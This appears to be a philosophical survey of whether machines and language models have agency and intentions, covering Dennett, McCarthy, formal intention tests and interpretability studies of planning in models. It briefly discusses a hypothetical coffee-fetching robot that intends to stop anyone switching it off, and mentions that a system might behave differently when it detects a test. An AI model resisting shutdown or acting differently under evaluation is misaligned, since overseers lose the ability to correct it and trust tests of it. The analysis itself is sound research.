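Jaeger also argues that organisms and computers relate instructions to material in opposite ways. Engineers keep software and hardware as separate as possible so that one machine can run many programs. A cell's genome resembles a Turing machine's tape, and the enzymes that read it resemble the machine's head. But the cell makes those enzymes by reading the genome, as if the tape produced its own head. The enzymes must also fold into the right shape, which depends on conditions throughout the cell that the genome doesn't encode.

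Jaeger infers that organisms deal with the world directly, whereas a program needs sensors and motors that someone else provides. This is true of today's robots, but it isn't clear why it should matter for agency. A woman who picks up a cup with an artificial hand is still acting, even though someone else made the hand, because her intention guides it.

The contrast matters more if it means machines can't produce themselves, but Jaeger grants that programs can imitate self-production. John von Neumann showed how to do this in cellular automata, grids whose squares change according to simple rules. A simulated cell doesn't make a real membrane, but a pattern on a grid can really break up if it stops renewing itself. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether a genuinely digital form of agency could arise.

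The courier might return to its charger whenever its battery ran low, but this only weakly resembles hunger, because a courier with a flat battery is intact and will work again when someone charges it. A robot could go further if it had to find its own energy and keep replacing its decaying parts, including the chips that run its program. The program would then produce the hardware that runs it, much as in a cell, although an engineer could still tell the two apart. Jaeger thinks a self-producing machine would need goals of its own, a new kind of computer architecture and far more adaptable materials, and he doubts that anyone will build one soon. But these obstacles don't rule out the possibility that a machine could be an agent.

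This reply answers the argument without rejecting its premises, but it somewhat weakens the thesis that agency is information processing. If we ran the robot's program on an office computer, the computer wouldn't make or replace any parts. If the robot is an agent and the office computer isn't, agency is computation plus a particular kind of material activity.

### Picking out what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, offer an argument that would exclude even the self-repairing robot if a program controlled everything it did. They distinguish small worlds, in which every problem is exactly defined, from the large world in which organisms live. A courier's designers might have prepared it for traffic, gates and flower beds, but not for a wedding procession. The argument goes roughly as follows:

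1. To solve a problem by following rules, a system needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a limited range of features to consider.
2. In the large world, nobody can list in advance every feature that might turn out to be relevant, and there may be infinitely many.
3. Relevant features have no essential property in common, so no general definition picks them out.
4. Rules of thumb don't solve the problem, because a system must already know which features matter to tell which rule suits its situation.
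5. If the system treats the choice of features as a further problem, it must first work out what is relevant to that problem, and so on without end.
6. So no algorithm can completely capture the process of picking out what is relevant. Organisms do pick out what is relevant, so their agency isn't fundamentally computation.

Steps 2 and 3 are plausible, but a learning algorithm needs neither a complete list nor a general definition. Nobody can list every way a horse might look, yet neural networks learn to recognise horses. Jaeger and colleagues object that engineers still provide, if only implicitly, the frame within which a network learns.

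But organisms also start with a frame. Jaeger and colleagues say that a bacterium uses evolved mechanisms to pick out what is relevant when it swims towards nutrients and away from toxins, though it has few alternatives and very little flexibility. The core of its method is to change direction less often while the sugar concentration is rising. If this counts as picking out what is relevant, a system that follows a simple rule can do it.

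They could answer that this rule evolved through an open-ended process that was impossible to specify in advance. That may be true, but it concerns the bacterium's ancestry, not what happens inside it as it swims. The ancestry also shows how to stop the regress in step 5. A bacterium doesn't have to work out which features to consider because it inherits dispositions that served its ancestors well enough, and a machine can get its initial dispositions from training.

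Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. But organisms don't capture relevance completely either, since they often overlook important things. Jaeger and colleagues also say that a choice need only be good enough. A program that chose well enough would not have to capture relevance completely, which is what they argue is impossible.

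*Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) presents a computational alternative based on affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer, such as sitting on a flat, stable chair. On this account, an agent builds an internal environment from its limited senses, infers what it could do there, and selects the action with the highest predicted usefulness and confidence. This doesn't explain why the agent considers some possibilities and ignores others, so learning would have to account for much of this selection.

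There is evidence that programs can learn to pick out relevant features. Critics of AI long maintained that common sense could not be computed. Barandiaran and Almendros, who reject the computational account of agency, report that language models have passed tests designed to require common sense and can explain jokes. Jaeger and colleagues could call this mimicry. But if a program picks out the same features as a person does, the remaining difference must be whether those features matter to it. The argument from relevance then depends on the earlier claim about goals.

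### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models such as ChatGPT. They accept that a computationalist could comfortably call these models agents, since they draw inferences from something like a representation of the world. But they conclude that the models are not autonomous agents by the enactive standard.

A model fails the individuality condition because it doesn't produce or maintain itself. Even identifying the system is hard, since it might be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which isn't specific to what it processes. This is less serious for a running agent built from a model, since its stored plans, memory and tools form a loop like the courier's.

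The model fails the normativity condition because engineers choose the error that training reduces, and a wrong answer puts nothing at risk for the model. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find its mistakes when asked, but never does so unprompted. This applies less to newer models, which developers train to check their work as they go.

On one view, a language model partly meets one condition for agency, which is being the source of its own interactions. It does nothing until it receives a prompt, but each word it writes becomes part of its next input. Engineers can also give it memory, planning procedures and tools, which let it direct more of its interactions.

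Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that if language models aren't agents, they are "interlocutor automata", machines that can take part in conversations. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks" because it lets people converse with a vast body of human writing. Its output is purpose-structured, because it learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and purpose-bounded, because further training keeps the output within limits that people can recognise as sensible. But the model itself has no purpose. They call booking a flight an action when a person does it and an operation when a model does it, and use "task" as the neutral word for both.

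Barandiaran and Almendros don't dismiss the technology. They dislike the label "stochastic parrot", partly because real parrots are agents and partly because it understates what the models can do. They reverse the philosopher Luciano Floridi's description of such systems as agency without intelligence, calling them collective intelligence without agency. They also think the models can change human agency. If a program completes a writer's sentence as she types and she accepts the words as her own, her intention has formed partly outside her, which they call "midtended" agency.

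Agents built from language models have become much more capable since Barandiaran and Almendros wrote, but better performance wouldn't change their verdict, which depends on how a system is organised. Their verdict also concerns a different kind of agency from the one in the standard theory of action. A bacterium passes the enactive test without having any intentions. So a system that fails the test might still have them, unless an intention requires a goal whose failure would threaten the system itself. The hunger striker and the honeybee make that requirement doubtful. If a model finds that a flight is full and books another to get its user to the same meeting, its having nothing to lose is a poor reason to deny that it intended to get her there.

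## What would show that a machine has an intention?

A travel program finds that a flight is full and books another. It may intend to get its user to a meeting, or it may just move down a list whenever a booking fails. We can't tell which from the booking alone. We need to know what evidence would distinguish these two cases, and whether to look for it in the program's behaviour or inside the program.

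### A thermostat with three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that we may ascribe a belief or an intention to a machine if the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He judged the usefulness of an ascription separately, by whether it helps us understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair it.

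McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when a room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no belief about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heating is on. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke people.

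Mental terms were more useful when the upstairs of McCarthy's own house became too hot. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The fault turned out to be a stuck valve, but both explanations were worth checking, and someone could think of them without knowing how either thermostat measured temperature. McCarthy thought we would need mental terms even if we had a program's complete code, because we often can't observe the program's current state, and simulating it in full might be a billion times too slow.

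McCarthy proposed judging the beliefs and goals we ascribe to a machine together, as a set. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and change sensibly as information comes in, and together with the goals they should account for much of what the machine does. We should also ascribe as few beliefs and goals as possible, and none to a stone. He compared this to breaking a cipher, where we can rarely prove that a solution is the only one but almost never find two unless the message is very short.

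These criteria also count against the rival reading of the courier robot, that it enjoys crushing flowers. That reading requires the robot's beliefs to be wrong every time it looks at the ground, and such beliefs would not be responding sensibly to observation.

McCarthy was less sure about intention. He was tempted to say that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He kept this as a sufficient condition but not as the whole definition. Even that condition seems too weak. A man on his way to a family dinner may believe that he will lose his temper with his brother, and that he could avoid it, without intending to lose it. McCarthy also mentioned a stricter proposal by the philosopher David Armstrong, which requires a commitment to doing the thing one way or another. This correctly excludes the man at dinner, because he wouldn't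 look for someone else to get angry with if his brother stayed at home.

### Three ways to predict a courier

Daniel Dennett had put forward a similar view in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He distinguished three stances we can take to predict what something will do. From the **physical stance**, we apply the laws of nature to the thing's physical state. For the courier, we would calculate what the charges on its chip and the currents in its motors will do. From the **design stance**, we ignore the physical details and assume the thing will work as designed. Someone who has read the courier's manual can predict that it will compare routes before it leaves.

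Taking the **intentional stance** toward something means treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will do what serves those wants. We can predict that the courier will take route A just from knowing that it wants to arrive quickly and that its map shows route A as the shorter one.

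In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasted two views of belief. On one, whether a person has a certain belief is an objective fact about her insides, like whether she has a certain virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, more like whether she has style or talent. Dennett drew on both views, holding that being a believer is just being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance, but that whether the stance works for a given system is an objective fact.

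Critics object that this makes agency a matter of the observer's convenience. One of Dennett's own examples seems to support them. Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone would have no more need to ascribe beliefs to us than we have to ascribe them to a thermostat. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a long forum summary of Dennett's essay, accepts that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent.

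Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real regularity, which exists whether or not anyone finds it convenient to use. Suppose a woman tells a friend by phone that she will meet him at the station at eight. He can predict in a moment that she will be there. To match his prediction, a Martian would have to follow every particle in her body, in her taxi and in the traffic. If the taxi broke down and she took a bus instead, the particles would move quite differently, and the friend would still be right. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that such success would seem marvellous and inexplicable to anyone who lacked the stance.

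*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a test for whether the stance picks out a regularity that other explanations miss. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells. Probably no single chemical mechanism covers all these behaviours and nothing else. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. A thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism covers everything it does. The courier is harder to place, because a single formula produces all its choices, but that formula refers to predicted results and how the courier ranks them.

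Dennett would not expect a sharp line here, since in his view there is "no magic moment" at which real representation begins. He pointed out that a thermostat's mechanism could be connected to different equipment and control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states can't mean anything very specific. As engineers add senses and abilities to a device, it becomes harder to make its states about something else without rebuilding it.

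### Evidence of agency

Like Dennett, List asks whether we need the intentional stance to explain a system. But he takes that need as evidence that the system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, physicists have reason to believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't conclude that gravity exists only in their explanations.

This is a good answer to the charge of convenience. Martians who never needed the stance would lack one kind of evidence about us, but we would still be agents. List's version also allows the evidence to be misleading. Block imagined a conversation machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table. It would be easy to predict from the intentional stance, since we could count on it to answer questions sensibly, and by Dennett's standard that makes it a believer. List can say that the machine's behaviour was evidence of agency, but that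 looking inside shows it is not an agent.

Evidence that a machine has an intention must show that an intentional explanation of its behavior succeeds, not just that a physical explanation is too difficult. Nobody can predict a storm in detail by following its molecules, but we do no better by supposing that the storm wants to reach the coast.

The stance also leaves many intentions undecided. When there is no penalty for damage, the courier takes route A, arrives early and crushes some flowers. We could have predicted this by supposing that it wants to be quick, or that it hates flowers, or both. We need a more exact test to find out which effects it intended.

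### Guaranteeing an outcome

Computer scientists have proposed such tests. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone who intends an outcome would act differently if her action made no difference to it. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance and is having lunch with Sibella. Louis gains 100 points if Rufus dies, loses 200 if he himself goes to jail, and doesn't care about Sibella.

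If the chance of jail is 10%, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80 points and doing nothing is worth 0. Now suppose Rufus is going to die anyway. Doing nothing is then worth 100, which is better than 80, so Louis intended to affect whether Rufus lives. If instead Sibella is going to die anyway, doing nothing is still worth 0 and planting the bomb is still better, so her death is a side effect.

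Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a second step, because someone can intend to affect something without intending what happens. If a surgeon operates on a patient with lung cancer and the patient dies, the surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived, but not to kill him. On their account, the intended outcome is the one the agent most prefers among those it thinks its action might bring about.

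*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work. In its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, leaving them alone would be just as good, so she intends to make them grow.

When damage costs nothing, the courier's 10-minute trip by route A is worth 10 points and its 15-minute trip by route B is worth 5. We can now ask what would make B as good as A:

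| What we guarantee if the courier takes B | Value of A | Value of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | The courier takes A |
| Arrival in 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | It intended to arrive quickly |
| A crushed flower bed | 10 | 5 | The damage was a side effect |

Ward and colleagues require the other action to become "just as good", while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require it to become *better*. B only becomes as good as A, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, the courier took the quick route without intending to affect when it arrived. Their test works for Louis because the bomb puts him at risk of jail, which he would be glad to avoid. Ward and colleagues' version also works for actions with no added drawback.

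Sometimes an agent has several reasons, and none of them is enough alone. Suppose a spiteful courier awards itself 8 points for crushing flowers, so that route A is worth 18. Route B is worth 10 if we guarantee only a quick arrival, and 13 if we guarantee only crushed flowers. If we guarantee both, it is worth 18, the same as A, so the courier intended both. Ward and colleagues also require the set of guaranteed outcomes to be as small as possible. Otherwise we could add anything to the set, such as the tyre marks the courier left on route A, and count that as intended too.

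Slightly simplified, the condition is

E[*U* | *a*] ≤ E[*U* | *a′*, with *Y* fixed as *a* would make it].

Here *a* is what the agent does, *a′* is an alternative, *U* is how good the result is for the agent, and E is the average over what the agent thinks might happen. *Y* is the smallest set of outcomes that makes the condition true, and the agent intends everything in it. The full definition also limits the guarantee to particular circumstances. Suppose an algorithm recommends addictive videos to keep people watching. Some viewers fall asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The algorithm doesn't intend this, because it would have happened whatever it recommended. Ward and colleagues point out that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second step gets this case wrong if a sleeping viewer is the best result the algorithm can get.

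### Means and side effects

The test counts both the final goal and the means to it as intended. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee, which requires it to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it and do just as well. So it intends each of them, including staying switched on, even though it values only the coffee. Now suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would have the same reason to burn the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

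Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss two cases where people have found this distinction important. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop case.

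The guarantee test distinguishes the two cases. In the original case, if the man were certain to be killed anyway, the five would still die unless someone pulled the lever, so his death is a side effect. In the loop case, if the trolley were certain to hit the man and stop even if nobody touched the lever, the five would be safe without any action. Hitting him is therefore a means of saving them, and whoever pulls the lever intends it.

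But the test treats his death differently from the collision. If we guarantee only that he dies, say of a heart attack, nothing stops the trolley. So by this test, the person at the lever intends to hit the man with a trolley but doesn't intend to kill him. That may be strictly correct, but it's a finer distinction than most people would make. It also arises only if we list the collision and the death as separate outcomes, so the result depends on how we divide up the situation.

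### Choosing the comparison

The definitions also assume that we know the agent's options and how it values their results. An engineer can read both from the courier's program. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that agents in general don't "have" complete sets of probabilities and values, and that working them out takes a lot of effort.

Even complete numbers may not be enough to settle the question. In another of their examples, Daniel can fund one of two programmes. The first supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and the second supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 point to him, and 1 point is subtracted for either programme. He picks the first, for a total of 8 points rather than 6. It seems obvious that he intends to support both schools and clinics.

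But if we guarantee 5 schools under the second programme, it becomes worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than 8, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test Daniel intended to support only the schools. We get the expected answer if we compare his choice with doing nothing. Guaranteed schools alone would then be worth 5 and guaranteed clinics alone 4, while both together would be worth 9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let whoever applies the definition choose which alternatives to compare, and suggest using a natural default, such as doing nothing, where there is one. This is reasonable, but two people who chose different defaults could ascribe different intentions to the same agent, so the ascription again depends partly on the observer's convenience.

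As Ward and colleagues acknowledge, their definition covers only one ordinary use of "intention", the intention *with which* an agent acts. A courier that recomputed its route every second and had no plans for the afternoon could satisfy it. The definition also does not cover how an intention guides an action. In the case of the faulty robot arm, whose decision to release a crate cut the power to its grip, the test can show that the robot wanted the crate released, but not that it released the crate intentionally.

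### Testing without knowing the values

Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of the test for systems whose values we don't know. We guarantee an outcome whatever the system does, and see whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the system intended that outcome. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition if the system always does what is best for it, and chooses an action over the alternative only if that action is strictly better.

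The courier example shows why the behavioural test needs the condition about ties. McCarthy's formula returns the first action listed if the robot prefers it and the second otherwise, so it returns the second in a tie. With A listed first, the courier switches to B once we guarantee a quick arrival, because it no longer prefers A. If an engineer had listed B first, the courier would stay on A, and the test would miss an intention that the original definition detects, even though both couriers have the same values.

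Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to agents that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Agents trained with coins in many different places stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of them, and Ward and colleagues conclude that these agents did intend to get it. Strictly, they would have to test every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which isn't feasible, so their result for the first agent shows only that the coin alone wasn't enough of a reason.

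The test also requires fixing an outcome without changing anything else that matters to the system. This is difficult with a language model because a sentence added to fix an outcome may also change what the model believes or aims at.

A more basic problem is that a thermostat passes the guarantee test. It leaves the heating off if a wood stove is certain to warm the room, so it apparently intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition covers "a very broad range of systems". They say the definition is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. But we were supposed to learn that from the intentional stance. The guarantee test is a good way to find out *which* outcomes an agent intends, once we have some other reason to think it is an agent.

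One response is to measure intention by degree. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes numerical measures of agency and intention to help assign responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. A scale might fit Dennett's gradual progression from thermostats to people better than a yes-or-no answer.

### Looking for the intention itself

Researchers can also open a system up and look for a state that does what intentions do. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a list of features that Williams took from work such as Bratman's to judge candidate states in language models:

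- The state has the function of making the world match its content.
- It can concern outcomes that are some way off.
- Its content can be abstract, so that more than one result would satisfy it.
- It commits the system, which means that it fits with other intentions and resists reconsideration.
- It plays a central part in planning.

Friedman and Duede think that researchers can't apply such a list by examining internal states in isolation. Williams doubted that the states he considered involved real commitment, partly because options the model had not selected still influenced what it did. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people plan like this too. A driver who takes the ring road may keep to the lane nearest the exits in case there is a traffic jam. Her second choice affects how she carries out her first, but she is still committed to the ring road. So the same internal finding might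 indicate weak commitment or careful planning. To tell which it is, we would have to see what the system does when its first plan runs into trouble.

They make a similar point about belief. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, without believing it. Belief and acceptance would lead her to say much the same things in court, but to act differently elsewhere, for example if the client asks to borrow her savings. If a probe finds something that the system treats as true, researchers can't tell whether the system believes it or only accepts it unless they also vary what is at stake.

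Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience, taken from a 2017 article by Krakauer and colleagues. Nobody would discover flight by studying a single feather. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and researchers had studied their brains by applying signals to the whole fish. They had to watch the fish hunt to realise that such broad signals mostly came from other fish and that prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

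Friedman and Duede therefore recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested. To test the travel program, we could cancel the meeting. If the program intended to get its user to the meeting, it should stop looking for flights, whereas a program that only works down a list will keep booking. We could also make every flight unavailable and see whether it looks for a train.

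They accept that behavioural evidence has limits. A result in one setting may not hold in another, and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. McCarthy had already pointed out that one mental state can stop another from showing. Someone who thinks his colleague is stupid may be too polite to say so. McCarthy added that a person who tried to understand a computer by defining each of its qualities through its behaviour would fail. She would have to propose a whole internal structure, including a memory and an arithmetic unit, and then test what it predicted.

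Friedman and Duede also suggest that we can often decide how far to trust a model without settling whether it has mental states. They may be right, but that sets the question about intention aside. Dennett's position is more relevant. He distinguished the pattern of beliefs and desires in a creature's behaviour from a matching pattern in its brain, and said that we could doubt the second without doubting the first. This is easier to accept for desires than for intentions because, if Bratman is right, an intention is a state that forms at one time and guides action later, so something has to last in between.

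Behaviour provides some evidence that a machine's decision persists. Suppose one robot courier chooses route B at the depot and stores that decision, while another compares the routes at every junction. If route A becomes slightly better along the way, the second switches to A and the first stays on B. But the second might also stay on B if its engineer had given it a penalty for turning. To tell them apart, we could look for a stored entry for route B and change it to route A, leaving the map, values and traffic unchanged. If the courier then turns at the next junction, the decision it made at the depot was still controlling its route.

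## Do language models have intentions?

If a robot courier stores its choice of route as an entry in memory, researchers know where to look for its decision. A language model has no such entry. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The cat sat on the", it calculates a probability for every possible next token, such as "mat" or "banana". The program then picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this thousands of times to write an essay. A speaker who intends to end with a joke has it in mind while she talks about other things, and it affects what she says before she tells it. A model that only works out the next token doesn't seem to need an ending until it gets there, so it doesn't seem to form an intention.

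This reasoning makes two mistakes. The first is to infer that because models learn by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all they do, which Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". How a system learned doesn't fully describe what it learned to do. For example, natural selection favored whatever helped herons leave descendants, and herons learned to fish as a result of abilities it favored. The second mistake is to think that the model starts each step from the text alone. As a model processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers, and it can use the lists from all earlier tokens when it predicts a later one. A state that forms early can therefore affect words that come much later. So a model that writes one token at a time could plan, but experiments are needed to find out whether any model does.

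### Writing towards a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the first line limits which words can end the second. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". As Maar, Paperno and colleagues recount in *What's the Plan?* (2026), the model's internal activity already represented "rabbit" when it reached the end of the first line. When Lindsey's team suppressed this representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a representation of that word.

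The change to the middle of the line is the most telling result. If the representation had affected only the last word, the model would still have written "like a starving" and then needed another ending. Maar and colleagues distinguish *forward planning', in which a model represents a later word in advance, from *backward planning*, in which that representation shapes the words leading up to that word. Backward planning resembles what Bratman called reasoning about means, because to end with "rabbit", the model needs a phrase that "rabbit" can complete.

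Lindsey and colleagues had only a few examples, all from one model whose inner workings are not public. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes. For each model, they averaged the activity at the ends of lines with one rhyme, such as "sick", and subtracted it from the average for another, such as "pain". They then added a multiple of this difference to the activity at the end of a new line. Except in the models that rhymed worst, the next line ended in the new rhyme about as often as it normally ended in the right one. For example, after a line ending in "reddish brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the added activity, it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

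To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the remaining words of the second line must have been leading towards that rhyme. The researchers found a similar effect outside poetry. When a question called for the answer "an eye", pushing a model towards "heart" made it write "a" instead of "an" more often, before it reached the noun.

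This is weaker evidence of a lasting plan than it may seem, because a model could write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and prepare only the last few words. In the model that Maar and colleagues examined most closely, the components that carried the rhyme forward mattered mainly towards the end of the line.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest usually got "an" right, partly because of internal states that represented "accountant". Removing such states made "an" less likely, while strengthening them fivefold made it more likely, even in middle-sized models that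 often got it wrong.

Couplets were harder. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the states that represented the rhyme at the end of the first line, the largest models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial effect given that they managed an ordinary rhyme only about 60% of the time. The middle of the second line also changed, but it led up to the new rhyme no better than the original middle did, so the models planned forward but not backward.

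Hanna and Ameisen's results seem to conflict with those of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3 models. The most likely explanation is that these models prepare a short phrase but not a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found some states that promoted a particular word and could also produce the phrase around it, such as "in the night". Their method also missed some of the states that represent a rhyme, which may have made backward planning harder to detect.

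Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, improvised when given the carrot line for which Haiku had planned a rhyme. Gemma answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the states that favoured "habit" had no effect until the last word. Yet the same model sometimes planned when it wrote computer code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which the programming language calls item 1. The model already represented that "1" when it wrote a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never specified which item to sort by.

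### A plan on file and a plan in use

A poet can keep track of a rhyme by thinking of a rhyming word as soon as she finishes the first line, or by looking back at that line when she needs a reminder. Either way, a scientist might find signs of the rhyme in her brain at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in three families of language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

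Researchers first trained probes to predict the last word of a rhyming couplet from a model's activity at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these predictions were much more accurate than those from activity at the start of the second line. The researchers then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of the continuations to the other rhyme. Five small components that copy information from the last word of the first line to the line break accounted for most of the effect. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, the same replacement did almost nothing, because those models continued to use information from the last word of the first line instead.

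The Qwen and Llama models therefore contained information about the ending that researchers could read but the models didn't use at that point. Hanna and Ameisen explain why reading off a future word is not enough to show that the model planned it. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict the later numbers, but the model doesn't have to plan them.

Even the state in Gemma-3-27B may not be an intention. It represents the rhyme, which the first line had already fixed, so it could be more like a belief that the first line ended in "-ight". Changing the state changes the second line's ending, so it probably does more than record that fact, but it doesn't determine which rhyming word the model uses. Haiku's "rabbit" is a better candidate for an intention because several words would have rhymed and the model had selected particular ones.

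### A model in a maze

An intention to end a line with "rabbit" would be very modest. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour closer to ordinary action. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, steered a marker across a grid with walls. The model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one step at a time until it reached a goal square or ran out of moves. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from empty to mazelike.

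The model behaved much as if it wanted to reach the goal. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were the best available, compared with 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. In another version, where a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal.

But keys also distracted it. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model picked it up in 17% of attempts. Three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. People get distracted too, so this doesn't show that the model had no intention of reaching the goal.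 But the goal in its instructions competed with an association from its training, and one function of an intention is to prevent such competition.

The researchers also trained a probe to say what was on each square, using the model's activity just before it began to reason. The probe got about 70 to 75% of squares right. Its best guesses at the positions of the marker and the goal were, on average, less than two steps out, though it was worse at finding walls. This decoded map made it possible to ask whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe:

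| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Averaged over all sizes, 58% of the mistakes would have been good moves if the decoded map had been accurate. We would expect this from an agent that pursues a goal with an imprecise picture of its surroundings. However, with only four possible moves, even an irrelevant map would make some mistakes look sensible by chance. At every size, the real grid also matched the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues got a closer match by allowing several possible positions for the marker and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

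Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time and all of the next five moves 7% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing. After the model reasoned, accuracy on the next move rose to 66%, but sequences of five or more moves became harder to predict. The longer plan may have moved into the written reasoning, where the model could look it up.

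It is not clear that the model uses the map. The researchers altered the model's activity to shift the position of the marker or the goal on the map. Changing one layer at a time had no effect at the tokens where the probes had worked. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the one just before the answer. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, changing a represented route usually changed the route the network took. The language model's map may not affect its moves, or the model may store the map in so many places that changing one makes no difference.

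### Williams's five properties

The philosopher Iwan Williams has compared states like these with human intentions, using five properties he drew from philosophers such as Bratman. In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he explains how well two kinds of internal state match those properties.

One is a *function vector*, a pattern of activity that makes a model perform a certain kind of task. If someone types "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a good model continues with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found a pattern that carries the task of giving opposites. When they inserted it while a model was processing the word "common", with no examples beforehand, the model answered "rare". The other is an *output feature*, a state that promotes a particular output, such as Haiku's representation of "rabbit". Williams's assessment is roughly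 this:

| Property | Function vector | Output feature |
|---|---|---|
| Directs what the system does | Some evidence, with doubts | Some evidence, with doubts |
| Can concern later events | Fairly strong case | Fairly strong case |
| Can be abstract | Fairly strong case | Fairly strong case |
| Commits the system | Weak case | Weak case |
| Feeds into planning | Not the subject of the research | Fairly strong case |

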